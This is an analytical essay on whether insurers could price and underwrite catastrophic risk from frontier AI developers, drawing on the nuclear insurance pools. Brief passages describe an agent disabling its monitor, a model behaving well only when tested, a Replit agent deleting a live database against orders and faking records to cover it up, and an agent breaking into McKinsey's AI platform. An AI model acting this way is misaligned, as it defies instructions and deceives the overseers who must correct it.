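AI developers buy much the same policies as other technology companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists three that matter most. Technology errors and omissions cover may pay if a developer's agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code. General liability cover may pay if AI inside a physical product injures someone. Cyber cover may occasionally pay if an agent creates a security flaw in somebody else's system. In 2025, brokers expected these policies to cover most or all of the AI failures seen by then.

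The policies are less suited to catastrophes. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout per claim at much less than the annual limit. If a developer had $500 million of cover a year but only $100 million per claim, and a $100 billion disaster counted as one claim, the insurer would pay a thousandth of the loss.

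Developers rarely disclose how much insurance they carry, but the market limits how much they can buy. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, provide cover in the low billions of dollars. Cristian Trout of AIUC estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover in total. Even that much would cover only a fifth of a $100 billion loss.

Anthropic said more about its own position in its October 2026 IPO filing. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's statement that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and reports that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also questioned insurers' expertise.

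Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Anthropic's includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The warning about insurance is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The filing's account of past events is more informative. Insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit and which an insurer would be very unlikely to make.

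A developer pays for any losses its insurance doesn't cover. Some companies formalize this with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes captives spreading among AI data centers, but these captives cover physical risks to the buildings and equipment, not harm caused by the models.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 and could pay a $20 billion claim themselves, but a smaller developer might not be able to. A developer with $50 billion of assets would lose all of it whether it caused $60 billion or $600 billion of damage, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. A captive insurer wouldn't change this, because its money comes from the developer.

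### Which underwriting steps carry over

An underwriter who wanted to insure a frontier developer would start with the steps that work for the electronics shop's refund agent.

| Step | Refund agent | Frontier developer | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the loss | A refund the shop didn't owe | An attack or accident in which a model played a decisive part | Partly; cause and liability are hard to establish |
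| Estimate frequency | Count failures in test conversations | Combine capability tests with guesses about attackers | No; it needs new knowledge |
| Bound severity | Cap refunds in the payment system | Cap only the insurer's payment | Only through the policy limit |
| Measure exposure | Conversations a year | What models can do, and who and what can use them | It needs new measures |
| Monitor | Logs and repeated tests | The same, plus security and use inside the company | Mostly |
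| Learn from claims | Many small errors | Near misses | Hardly |
| Hold capital | A modest sum across many policies | Potentially the whole loss | Only for a capped share |

It is hard to define a catastrophic AI loss in a way that someone could later prove. Suppose a group releases a pathogen, and investigators find that the group had asked a chatbot 200 questions, 180 of which textbooks would have answered. Whether the other 20 answers made the attack possible depends on what the group could have done without the chatbot, and investigators couldn't learn that from the logs. A court would then have to decide whether the developer was liable to the victims.

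The policy could avoid the argument over whether the model's answers caused an attack by paying whenever the attacker had received answers on an agreed list of dangerous topics. That trigger is precise, but the insurer would also pay for attacks that would have happened anyway. After a cyberattack, the insurer might refuse to pay because a government was behind it, so the claim would depend on identifying the hackers. An accident inside the developer's own offices is simpler to assess, since one company owns the model, the computers and the logs.

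Leung and colleagues say an insurable loss must happen by chance. A stranger's attack can meet this test, as a burglary does for a homeowner. But if the developer knew of a prompt that unlocked dangerous answers and did nothing, it would be in a similar position to the bank that kept using a model it knew overvalued farmhouses.

### What capability tests say about frequency

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Testers might ask it to exploit a flaw in a copy of a real system, or to correct the mistakes in a laboratory procedure. They often switch off the model's safeguards first, to see what it can do if somebody gets past those safeguards.

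An insurer could use the result in a calculation like this one, with invented figures. Each year, 20 groups try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model's help then raises the group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of extra attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. If an attack costs $100 billion, the expected cost is $200 million a year.

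Capability tests help estimate the last of these numbers, and red teaming helps estimate the chance of getting past the safeguards. Neither shows how many groups will try. If each number could be five times too high or too low, the expected cost could be from $1.6 million to $25 billion.

A capability test is most useful when the model clearly fails. If the model can't help with an attack, it adds almost no risk, however many people try. But the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and an attacker with better tools might succeed a few months later. If the model succeeds, the test shows only that the danger is real. Mythos could find flaws in every major browser, but this doesn't show how many criminals will obtain such a model, or how many flaws will remain when they do. Testing the model also wouldn't measure how much Anthropic reduced the risk by giving operators of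 critical infrastructure early access.

Misuse is also difficult to price because attackers choose their targets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that when one organization improves its security, others may become more attractive. If one developer makes its safeguards much harder to beat, some attackers will switch to a competitor's model. The careful developer deserves its discount, but an insurer covering both companies may pay almost as much as before. Deductibles and premiums also don't influence attackers, who aren't the policyholders. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers "will always struggle" to control or price criminal misuse.

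*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that a government agency survey experts, including some at the developers, to estimate the odds of catastrophic losses. Each expert would give an estimate and predict how the others will answer. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 15% of them will put a risk above 1 in 1,000 and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, experts who believe that most of the others are honest maximize their own expected score by answering honestly.

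Developers would still want to report low risks, because the answers determine what they pay. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and drawing most of the experts from elsewhere. He also says the method needs more testing. Even if it works perfectly, it can only reveal what experts believe, so it would miss any route to disaster that they all overlook.

### What a clean test record can show

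Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, and the trials were independent and representative of real use, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 100. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000.

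For a $100 billion loss, annual odds of 1 in 10,000 mean an expected cost of $10 million a year, and odds of 1 in 100 mean $1 billion. An insurer that charged $50 million a year would collect five times the expected cost in the first case and a twentieth of it in the second.

A laboratory could run 30,000 conversations quickly, but they would represent only a tiny fraction of a year's use. If people have a billion conversations a year with a model, annual odds of 1 in 10,000 mean one catastrophe in 10 trillion conversations. To rule out a higher rate, testers would need 30 trillion conversations without a catastrophe, equal to 30,000 years of use.

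The assumptions are also hard to meet. As with AIUC's test scenarios, many trials may be variations on the same attack. If the 30,000 trials covered only 100 kinds of attack, the bound could be as high as 3%. Real attackers also don't pick their prompts at random. In tests for loss of control, a model that could recognize the test might behave well only during the test.

An underwriter therefore has to work out what would have to go wrong, in what order, and what would stop it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that insurers turn to causal models like this when past losses are a poor guide, and calls the results inherently speculative. The models can still be useful. For example, if a cyberattack requires a stolen AI model, a flaw in a bank's software and a failure to notice the intrusion, the insurer can ask what the developer has done about each.

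### Severity, exposure and models that never leave the company

The shop limits its losses with payment software that blocks refunds above $10,000 a day. Some catastrophic risks have partly equivalent safeguards. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers. But an AI developer's insurer doesn't control those companies, and nothing comparable limits a pathogen once it spreads.

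The insurer can still limit its payout to, say, $1 billion. It would then owe the same amount whether the damage was $2 billion or $200 billion, so it wouldn't need to know how bad the worst case could be. Its expected payout on the $100 billion disaster would be $10 million a year if the annual chance were 1 in 100, and $100,000 if it were 1 in 10,000. The odds are as uncertain as before, but the insurer can survive misjudging them. But the price would reflect only 1% of the harm, so it would give the developer a weak incentive to prevent the rest.

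The number of customer conversations is a poor measure of a developer's exposure. A single user with a dangerous plan could add far more to the risk of catastrophe than a billion requests for recipes, which add almost nothing. An insurer that charged by the conversation would also charge nothing for models with no outside users, such as the AI agents that developers use to help build their next models. An agent that can change the company's code might disable the software that monitors it.

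For such models, the underwriter needs to know how many copies are running, which systems they can change and who would notice if one misbehaved. The fee that Trout proposed in 2024 avoids part of the problem because developers would pay it for each training run, whether or not they released the model. The fee would rise with effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, but it would be the same for a model locked in a test environment and one with access to the developer's main systems.

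*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a premium based mainly on scale discourages risky activity even if it doesn't reward care. For example, a developer might train fewer very large models if each one added $100 million to its insurance bill, but the premium would give it no extra reason to make them safer.

### Monitoring, claims and capital

Of these steps, monitoring probably carries over best. An insurer that covers thousands of shops can't inspect them all closely, but one that covers five AI developers could keep engineers at each. According to the same article, insurers make more effort to prevent losses under a few large policies than under many small ones. The insurer could test new models before the developer used them internally, check who is able to copy a model, and make cover for a new model conditional on the results. To allow this, developers would have to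 let outsiders see some of their most valuable secrets.

A warning may come too late. If the shop notices a problem after a day, it switches off the agent and has lost at most $10,000. But if thieves copy a model onto their own computers, the developer can't switch off that copy.

Insurers learn very little from claims when events are this rare. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer's annual chance of a $100 billion loss is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Its expected loss is $505 million a year. After ten years without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the chance is 1 in 100 only from 50% to about 48%, and the expected loss to about $480 million a year. A single disaster would raise that probability to 99%, but the $100 billion loss would already have occurred.

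Pooling the whole industry's record doesn't help much. If five developers each went ten years without a catastrophe, that would give 50 developer-years of data, and by the 3/n rule the annual rate could still be as high as 6% per developer. Near misses are more informative. The espionage campaign that used Claude showed which safeguards failed and how Anthropic caught the hackers, though someone still has to judge how much worse it could have become.

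The private market fails most clearly at providing capital. To be sure of paying a $100 billion claim, insurers would need to set aside $100 billion, about 9% of all the capital of American property and liability insurers. An 8% return on that capital would cost $8 billion a year. If the annual odds of the claim were 1 in 100, the expected loss would add $1 billion, making the premium $9 billion before expenses. If the odds were 1 in 10,000, the 1-in-200 standard wouldn't require any capital for this risk, and insurers could charge as little as $10 million. Nobody can measure the actual probability, so the premium could differ by a factor of 900 depending on which estimate an insurer uses.

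An AI catastrophe might also reduce insurers' capital just when they needed it. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for roughly three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched. If a disaster made investors lose faith in AI, insurers holding shares would lose money on their investments and their policies at the same time.

### Is everyday insurance a proving ground?

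Trout and colleagues believe that insuring everyday uses of AI agents will be "the proving ground" for insuring the extreme risks of the companies that make the models. They admit that developers are few and that their insurers would need to concentrate more on preventing losses. Their argument needs four premises, two of which they leave unstated:

1. Everyday insurance will produce incident records, standards, audits, tests and monitoring.
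2. Insuring extreme losses requires the same things.
3. Methods that work on small failures will also work on extreme ones.
4. Insurers will learn enough before the extreme losses arrive.

Everyday insurance is already producing some of these tools. AIUC-1 has put agents through audits and thousands of adversarial tests that they might not otherwise have had. Insurers might keep what they learn to themselves. In response to this concern, Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop safety measures for anesthesia. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths and premiums. The project is a good precedent for sharing data, but it had many claims to study, and extreme AI losses won't produce many.

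Both kinds of insurance also need audits and tests, but these check different things. For example, checking whether the shop's agent follows the returns policy would not prepare an auditor to check whether a frontier developer's model can help make a pathogen. More general skills could carry over, such as verifying a company's logs, writing a clear policy and recognizing a manager who doesn't understand the safeguards.

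Underwriting methods that work for small AI failures may not work for extreme ones. Most everyday losses happen because a model is unreliable, while an attacker needs a model that works well. If a new version makes half as many mistakes, an insurer of customer service agents would lower its premiums, even though the same improvement could make the model more useful to a terrorist. Everyday claims might then fall while catastrophic risk rises.

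The strongest argument for extending these methods to catastrophic losses is that some small failures have the same causes as large ones. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. In another case, an autonomous agent broke into the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours and could have rewritten the instructions that governed the platform. An insurer that had to pay for such incidents would learn something about agents that disobey or attack other systems. It could test how much by checking whether the models that most often ignore instructions at work also do worst in tests for loss of control. Biological attacks have no equivalent, because an agent working for a shop has no small failures that resemble making a pathogen.

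Trout and colleagues think that cover in the billions for companies using AI agents is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They also say that a growing number of experts expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, by the end of the decade. Insurers might therefore only begin to offer cover on this scale at about the time such AI arrives. Trout and colleagues recommend starting now, which is sensible but doesn't show that there will be enough time.

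Their own advice would also limit what insurers learn about extreme losses. Besides the exclusion for upstream models, they want insurers at a minimum to begin excluding AI catastrophes they cover silently. This would protect the insurers but leave them little reason to study the losses they had excluded. The shop's insurer would learn mostly about refunds. Someone else would have to take on the extreme risks, and insurers would have to pass their knowledge on to them. The argument gives a good reason to develop auditors, logs and shared records now, but much less reason to expect that these will produce a reliable price for insuring a $100 billion loss.

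### Terrorism and Covid as a test

Insurers have faced extreme losses before in lines of business they knew well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they priced the risks of cyberattacks and nuclear accidents tolerably well, had mixed results with pandemics, and failed completely with terrorism.

Before September 2001, American commercial policies usually included terrorism at no extra cost. Earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but US insurers had hardly reacted. After the September 11 attacks, they excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. According to Trout and colleagues, bank loans required insurance that borrowers could no longer get, which halted major construction projects and grounded commercial flights.

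Covid had a similar effect on business interruption insurance, which replaces the income of a business that has to close. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants, and fires close 50 of them each year at a cost of $100,000 each. It pays $5 million a year and can predict this quite well. If a lockdown closes all 10,000 for as long as a fire would, the insurer pays $1 billion, or 200 years of ordinary claims. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many also thought they had excluded pandemics, then lost in court because their policy wording was unclear.

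Life insurers got through Covid fairly well. They had used records of past epidemics to model a surge in deaths, and European capital rules required them to allow for one. Long experience with ordinary deaths wouldn't have prepared them, just as long experience with fires didn't prepare property insurers for lockdowns or terrorism. This counts against the proving-ground argument, at least the version in which insurers learn to handle catastrophes mainly through everyday practice.

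The article instead distinguishes "known unknowns", risks that insurers recognize but can't measure exactly, from "unknown unknowns", risks they haven't considered. It argues that insurers can price the first kind but not the second. On this view, insurers may be able to price AI catastrophes, because people often discuss them.

The evidence fits the distinction between known and unknown risks less well than the article suggests. Terrorism was already a known risk in 2001, since insurers had paid claims for several attacks. Life insurers were familiar with pandemics, but property insurers overlooked them. If risks are classed as known or unknown by how well insurers priced them, the distinction can't predict how well insurers will price the next one.

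There are also reasons to discount these successes somewhat. As the article acknowledges, limits and exclusions protected the cyber and nuclear insurers from the largest losses. Their records are therefore evidence only that they could price a capped share of a catastrophe. Life insurers were lucky in one respect, because Covid mainly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance than parents with young children. A pathogen that killed people of working age would be a much harder test.

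The article also treats cyber insurance generously. It attributes the jump in cyber insurers' losses in 2020 and 2021 to an unforeseen effect of the pandemic, and so counts them as pandemic losses rather than cyber losses. But the insurers may be partly to blame. Trout, the article's lead author, and colleagues describe elsewhere how cyber insurers delayed requiring better security.

The insurers most exposed to an AI catastrophe may never have sold a policy to an AI developer. If someone started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, life insurers would owe the same for each death as in a natural epidemic, and no limit in the developer's own policy would reduce what they owed. Their underwriters could know about AI risk in general and still not account for it if they think it belongs to another department.

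## Who could underwrite frontier developers behind a state guarantee

If private insurers can't hold enough capital to cover a $100 billion AI disaster, a government could promise to pay the rest. Such a guarantee, or state backstop, solves the capital problem because a government can borrow after the disaster instead of setting money aside beforehand. But someone still has to decide which developers get the guarantee and on what terms. If the state charged them all the same fee, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

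Suppose the state covers five frontier developers for losses between $2 billion and $100 billion, and each must find private cover for the first $2 billion. An underwriter has to set the conditions for joining, inspect the five companies, charge the riskier ones more and keep monitoring them all as they train new models.

### Where the skills are now

No single group can do the whole job.

| Part of the job | Who can do much of it now | What is missing |
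|---|---|---|
| Set entry conditions | Insurers can write and enforce conditions; developers know which safeguards matter | Developers would be writing their own rules |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Developers and government evaluators | Insurers may be unable to check the results |
| Inspect security, logs and internal use | Audit firms and developers' security staff | Auditors with experience of frontier models |
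| Price the differences | Insurers | Claims to learn from |
| Pay victims | Insurers | Experience of an AI disaster |

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, AI developers have virtually all the relevant technical expertise. Specialist insurers' experience is mostly with narrower systems, such as loan models and customer service agents.

Government evaluators can test models using classified information, such as how a hostile state plans its cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from these tests with insurers. An insurer could then charge more for a model that scored 4 out of 5 for help with cyberattacks than for one that scored 2. The insurer would not learn how to carry out the attacks, but it would have to trust the scores without checking them.

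According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois has passed the first state law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the law applied to all five developers in the example, auditors would produce 15 reports by the end of 2030. An underwriter could require the full report before offering cover, compare developers and check whether each had fixed the previous year's faults. The work would also train auditors whom an insurer could later hire. The audits would be less useful for pricing if they checked only that a developer had followed its own procedures, and a yearly report could miss several new models.

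### How nuclear insurers built their skill

In the 1950s, American power companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of large reactors to buy as much liability coverage as private insurers would sell at a reasonable price. At the time, that was $60 million of coverage. The government promised another $500 million per accident, and the act capped the industry's liability at the total.

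Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a joint underwriting association, which selects and prices risks for a group of insurers. Each insurer takes a fixed share of every policy and owes only that share of a loss. The group had 23 members in 2019. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes the pool in a draft of its 2021 report to Congress, though ANI itself contributed much of that part of the report.

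There have been too few nuclear accidents for ANI to calculate a price from past losses, so it relies on judgment informed by specialist staff. ANI's *Engineering* lists staff with backgrounds in engineering, reactor operations and health physics, the study of protecting people from radiation. They inspect plants, review planned changes and advise operators on reducing risks.

In *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, Seth Breitmaier, who directs one of ANI's engineering teams, described how ANI assesses a new plant. ANI's engineers look at areas including fire protection, radioactive waste, groundwater monitoring and emergency plans. They also consider how the plant would cope with natural hazards. If it would cope badly, ANI may refuse cover or change the plant's engineering rating factor, which can raise the premium. Population density and expensive property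 nearby, such as a data center, also affect the premium.

ANI gets involved before a plant can cause a nuclear accident. During construction it usually provides a small $1 million policy, and its engineers follow the operator's progress for years before the reactor starts. An AI insurer could similarly issue a small policy when a developer plans a training run and inspect the safeguards during training. It would grant full cover only when the developer was about to put the model to use.

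ANI also puts about 75% of each liability premium into a reserve that it can spend only on losses and related expenses. After ten years it returns part of the money, depending on the whole industry's losses. If an AI developer paid a $100 million premium on these terms, about $75 million would go into the reserve. The developer could get some of that back, but it might lose the refund if a competitor had an accident, which gives it a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Its own carelessness would still cost it relatively little because the other developers would share the loss, so an insurer would need to charge careless developers more.

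### How operators insure and inspect one another

ANI's policy pays up to $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, even if their plants weren't involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $165.9 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the total, including ANI's policy, is about $16.3 billion.

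A separate company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants. It is a mutual, owned by the nuclear power companies it insures. Operators must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up the site after an accident, and NEIL is the only provider, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

NEIL can demand extra money from its members after a bad year, up to ten times their annual premium. To make sure they could pay, it requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that NEIL has never made such a demand, and that staff engineers and contractors support its loss-prevention work.

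Operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Teams of experienced operators visit each plant and report privately. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to these highly critical reviews and to the involvement of top executives from every American nuclear station.

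Insurance seems to give INPO some of its power. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is one commentator's account, but the incentive is plausible, since NEIL's owners would have to help pay for a careless member's accident. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says ANI inspects independently of INPO and the NRC but stays in touch with them to avoid repeating work.

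The companies also share each other's losses. In 2019 ANI's members passed 27.1% of the exposure on each liability policy to NEIL. So NEIL would lose money if its own engineers missed a danger to the plant, and also if ANI's engineers missed a danger to the public.

### Did the ratings and inspections work?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index, which suggests that the ratings aren't random. But Breitmaier says ANI follows the NRC's reviews and reads INPO's work when it can, which would produce some correlation even if ANI's own inspections added no information.

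The article also cites a 1981 study, which inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years. An official 1975 report had estimated one every 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means an accident every four years, and the report's rate means one every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

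The insurers may deserve less credit than this suggests, because premiums cover the cost of capital as well as expected losses. In the opening example of a single $30 million risk, the premium was nine times the expected loss. If the 1981 study didn't remove all of these extra charges, the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than it inferred. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another accident like Three Mile Island. At a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten. Either reactors became much safer or the insurers' original estimate was too high.

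Claims provide little further evidence. From 1957 to 2018, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, including $71 million for Three Mile Island. Estimates collected by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the off-site costs of the most extreme accidents at American plants between $6 billion and $57 billion. ANI would pay less than 1% of the highest estimate.

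The evidence on safety is encouraging but indirect. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, though this measures reliability more than safety. Wolak and Taylor, who were looking for lessons for bank regulation, credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. But INPO, the regulator and the insurers were all active in the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. INPO also covers every American nuclear station, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison.

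### Where AI developers differ

ANI's work on new types of reactor may be a better comparison for AI than its work with familiar customers, whose reactor designs are well understood and change slowly. ANI set up a special group for new reactor types about three years before the podcast. Breitmaier says that unfamiliar technology takes longer to review, that ANI's team is small, and that a site with a history of industrial or radioactive use can take months to review.

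AI developers wouldn't wait six months for an insurer to review each new model. If each of the five developers put a new model into use every four months, the insurer would have 15 models a year to review, and developers would replace each one before its review ended. The insurer would have to keep inspectors at each company and concentrate on its security and safeguards, which change less often than its models.

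ANI also works alongside a regulator that can refuse a license. Where AI developers need no license, an insurer would have to write many of the rules itself and could enforce them only if developers needed its cover.

Claims would be harder too. After a nuclear accident serious enough to trigger a special provision of Price-Anderson, victims have to prove their injury, the size of the loss and that the radiation caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Without a similar law for AI, the victims of a cyberattack might spend years arguing over whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

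Finally, far fewer companies would share the cost. Five developers would each have to pay about $3.2 billion to raise the $15.8 billion that reactor owners could owe.

### Three ways to divide the work

The main assessor in an insurance system for frontier AI could be in any of three places. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements on frontier developers.

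| | Specialist insurers assess and take the first layer | Developers form a mutual and lend it engineers | State assesses; insurers price and handle claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strong on contracts, weaker on frontier models | Strongest | Strong on classified threats, weaker on developers' methods |
| Independence | Moderate, with only a few customers | Weak unless outsiders have real power | Strong commercially, but open to political pressure |
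| Money at stake | Perhaps $500 million | Perhaps $10 billion | Mostly taxpayers' money |
| Speed | Fast once it has hired experts | Fast if competitors cooperate | Probably slow to build |

**Specialist insurers.** Armilla, AIUC or Munich Re could hire frontier AI experts and assess developers for a group of insurers. They already write policies and handle disputes, and the insurers would lose money if they trusted a careless developer. But the insurers' stake would be small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects a few large insurers to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. It expects the market to fail much above $500 million, which would be half a percent of the loss in a $100 billion disaster.

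An insurer with five equal customers would lose a fifth of its business if it refused one. The state would also need to separate testing from selling, because AIUC has a conflict of interest over its own standard. It could require the insurers to keep a minimum share of the risk and hire another firm to repeat some of the tests.

Developers could insure each other through a mutual, which could borrow engineers who know how companies train and protect frontier models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites similar loans in the nuclear industry and says that nearly all the most prominent cases of insurers succeeding as regulators involve mutuals. If one member's accident costs the others money, they have a reason to support strict inspections.

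If each of the five developers paid $200 million a year and the mutual, like NEIL, could demand ten times that after a disaster, it could raise $10 billion, or 20 times the specialist insurers' $500 million. But the developers might be short of cash then, because a disaster could make investors abandon the whole industry. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* notes that NEIL depends on one market and two main products. A new AI mutual would also depend on fewer companies than NEIL does.

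Lending engineers is also more awkward for AI developers than for power companies, many of which sell in different regions and lose little when another operator learns how they train their staff. An AI engineer who inspected a competitor might learn how to build that competitor's next model. The mutual could use permanent staff for the most secret work and stop borrowed engineers from inspecting direct competitors, but with only five members, that would leave few people to choose from.

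The five developers could also collude. If they all wanted to release models quickly, they might agree on weak conditions. Independent directors and a state veto over the guarantee would make this harder.

A public agency could assess the risk using classified tests, and the law could give it access to developers' systems. Private insurers would use its findings to set premiums, write the policies and pay victims. Their experience handling claims would be valuable, because even a modest disaster takes a lot of administration. Of the $71 million paid after Three Mile Island, $29 million went on expenses.

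The agency's staff wouldn't lose money if they approved a dangerous developer, though a public failure could end their careers. They might also face pressure to support a domestic company against foreign competitors. Trout argued in a 2024 proposal that an agency would find risk assessment costly and would struggle to learn what developers know.

At the time, he proposed combining the expert survey and the training-run fees in a compulsory government program, with no private insurers in between. He did not want fees like those the government once charged nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower that fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running the plant more safely.

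The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching method called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets (√5)², or $5 million, and the state adds nothing. If five developers give $1 million each, it gets (5 × √1)², or $25 million, of which the state pays $20 million. The method gives more money to research that several developers find useful, but they could exploit it by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

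None of the three arrangements looks good enough alone, and a mixture closer to the nuclear system seems more promising. A mutual would inspect its members and bear the first losses, while government evaluators would repeat some of its tests and could withhold the guarantee. Established insurers would handle claims and take a share of the mutual's risk. This would use developers' knowledge and money without letting them approve themselves. But it would take longer to set up than any of the three, because the mutual, the evaluators and the insurers would first have to agree on who checks what.

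### Trout's case for a narrow, deep mandate

Developers might not form a mutual voluntarily, so Cristian Trout's 2025 paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a law that would make them buy cover. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit if such a law increased demand for AI audits and insurance. He discloses his job there and says AIUC didn't fund the research.

His mandate has three main features:

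- It is narrow, applying only to the few developers at the frontier and to specific catastrophic risks.
- It is deep, requiring cover of about $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for events such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- It restricts who can provide the cover, barring insurers owned by a single developer and requiring a high financial strength rating, such as A or better from the rating agency AM Best.

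Trout contrasts this with a mandate for thousands of companies to buy perhaps $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete for that business, spread their attention over many customers and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, which would do little to restrain them.

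He expects the deeper mandate to force the creation of one specialised insurer. In his view, governments should encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers create a joint underwriting association like ANI if the developers refuse. He thinks the mutual would charge less because it would return its surplus to members, and would do more to prevent losses.

Trout favours a monopoly because an insurer that pays for safety research may otherwise lose the benefit to competitors. If one insurer spent $50 million on research that made developers safer, a competitor that hadn't paid for the research could offer those developers a lower price.

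Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer could reduce claims by keeping every developer's standards low, because where developers are liable only for negligence, courts often compare them with the rest of the industry. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. He suggests requiring the insurer to search regularly for threats that nobody has yet considered.

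The price would probably be high. If the insurer charged 10% of a $2 billion limit, each developer would pay $200 million a year, enough to cover one full payout every ten years. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He thinks the major developers can afford the price, and suggests that smaller ones might carry less cover.

Trout and colleagues see catastrophe bonds as a possible source of capital. These bonds would pass part of the risk to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happened. But investors would still need an expert insurer to assess the developers before they could judge a fair return.

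### Objections to the mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff, the critics of cyber insurance, expect insurers to struggle to price the differences between AI developers. Trout accepts that this is hard but says a government agency would struggle too. Insurers could still refuse cover to a developer that lacked a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers that lack multi-factor authentication. They could also discourage growth by raising premiums with scale.

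The reply about safeguards is the stronger of the two, because an insurer can require better protection against model theft without knowing the exact odds of a disaster. But it must still know which safeguards work, or developers could end up paying for expensive ones that attackers can easily get around. The price differences might also be too small to change what developers do. If premiums differed by 40%, as they can between nuclear plants, the gap on a $200 million premium would be $80 million a year, which a developer might willingly pay to release a model a month earlier.

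Insurers might also lobby to limit what developers owe. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against insurers, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. These points are less reassuring for a mutual, because the AI developers would own it. Power companies and their suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they needed a liability limit to stay in the nuclear business. The limit has lasted since 1957, and the American Nuclear Society says the NRC's authority under the Price-Anderson Act currently expires at the end of 2065.

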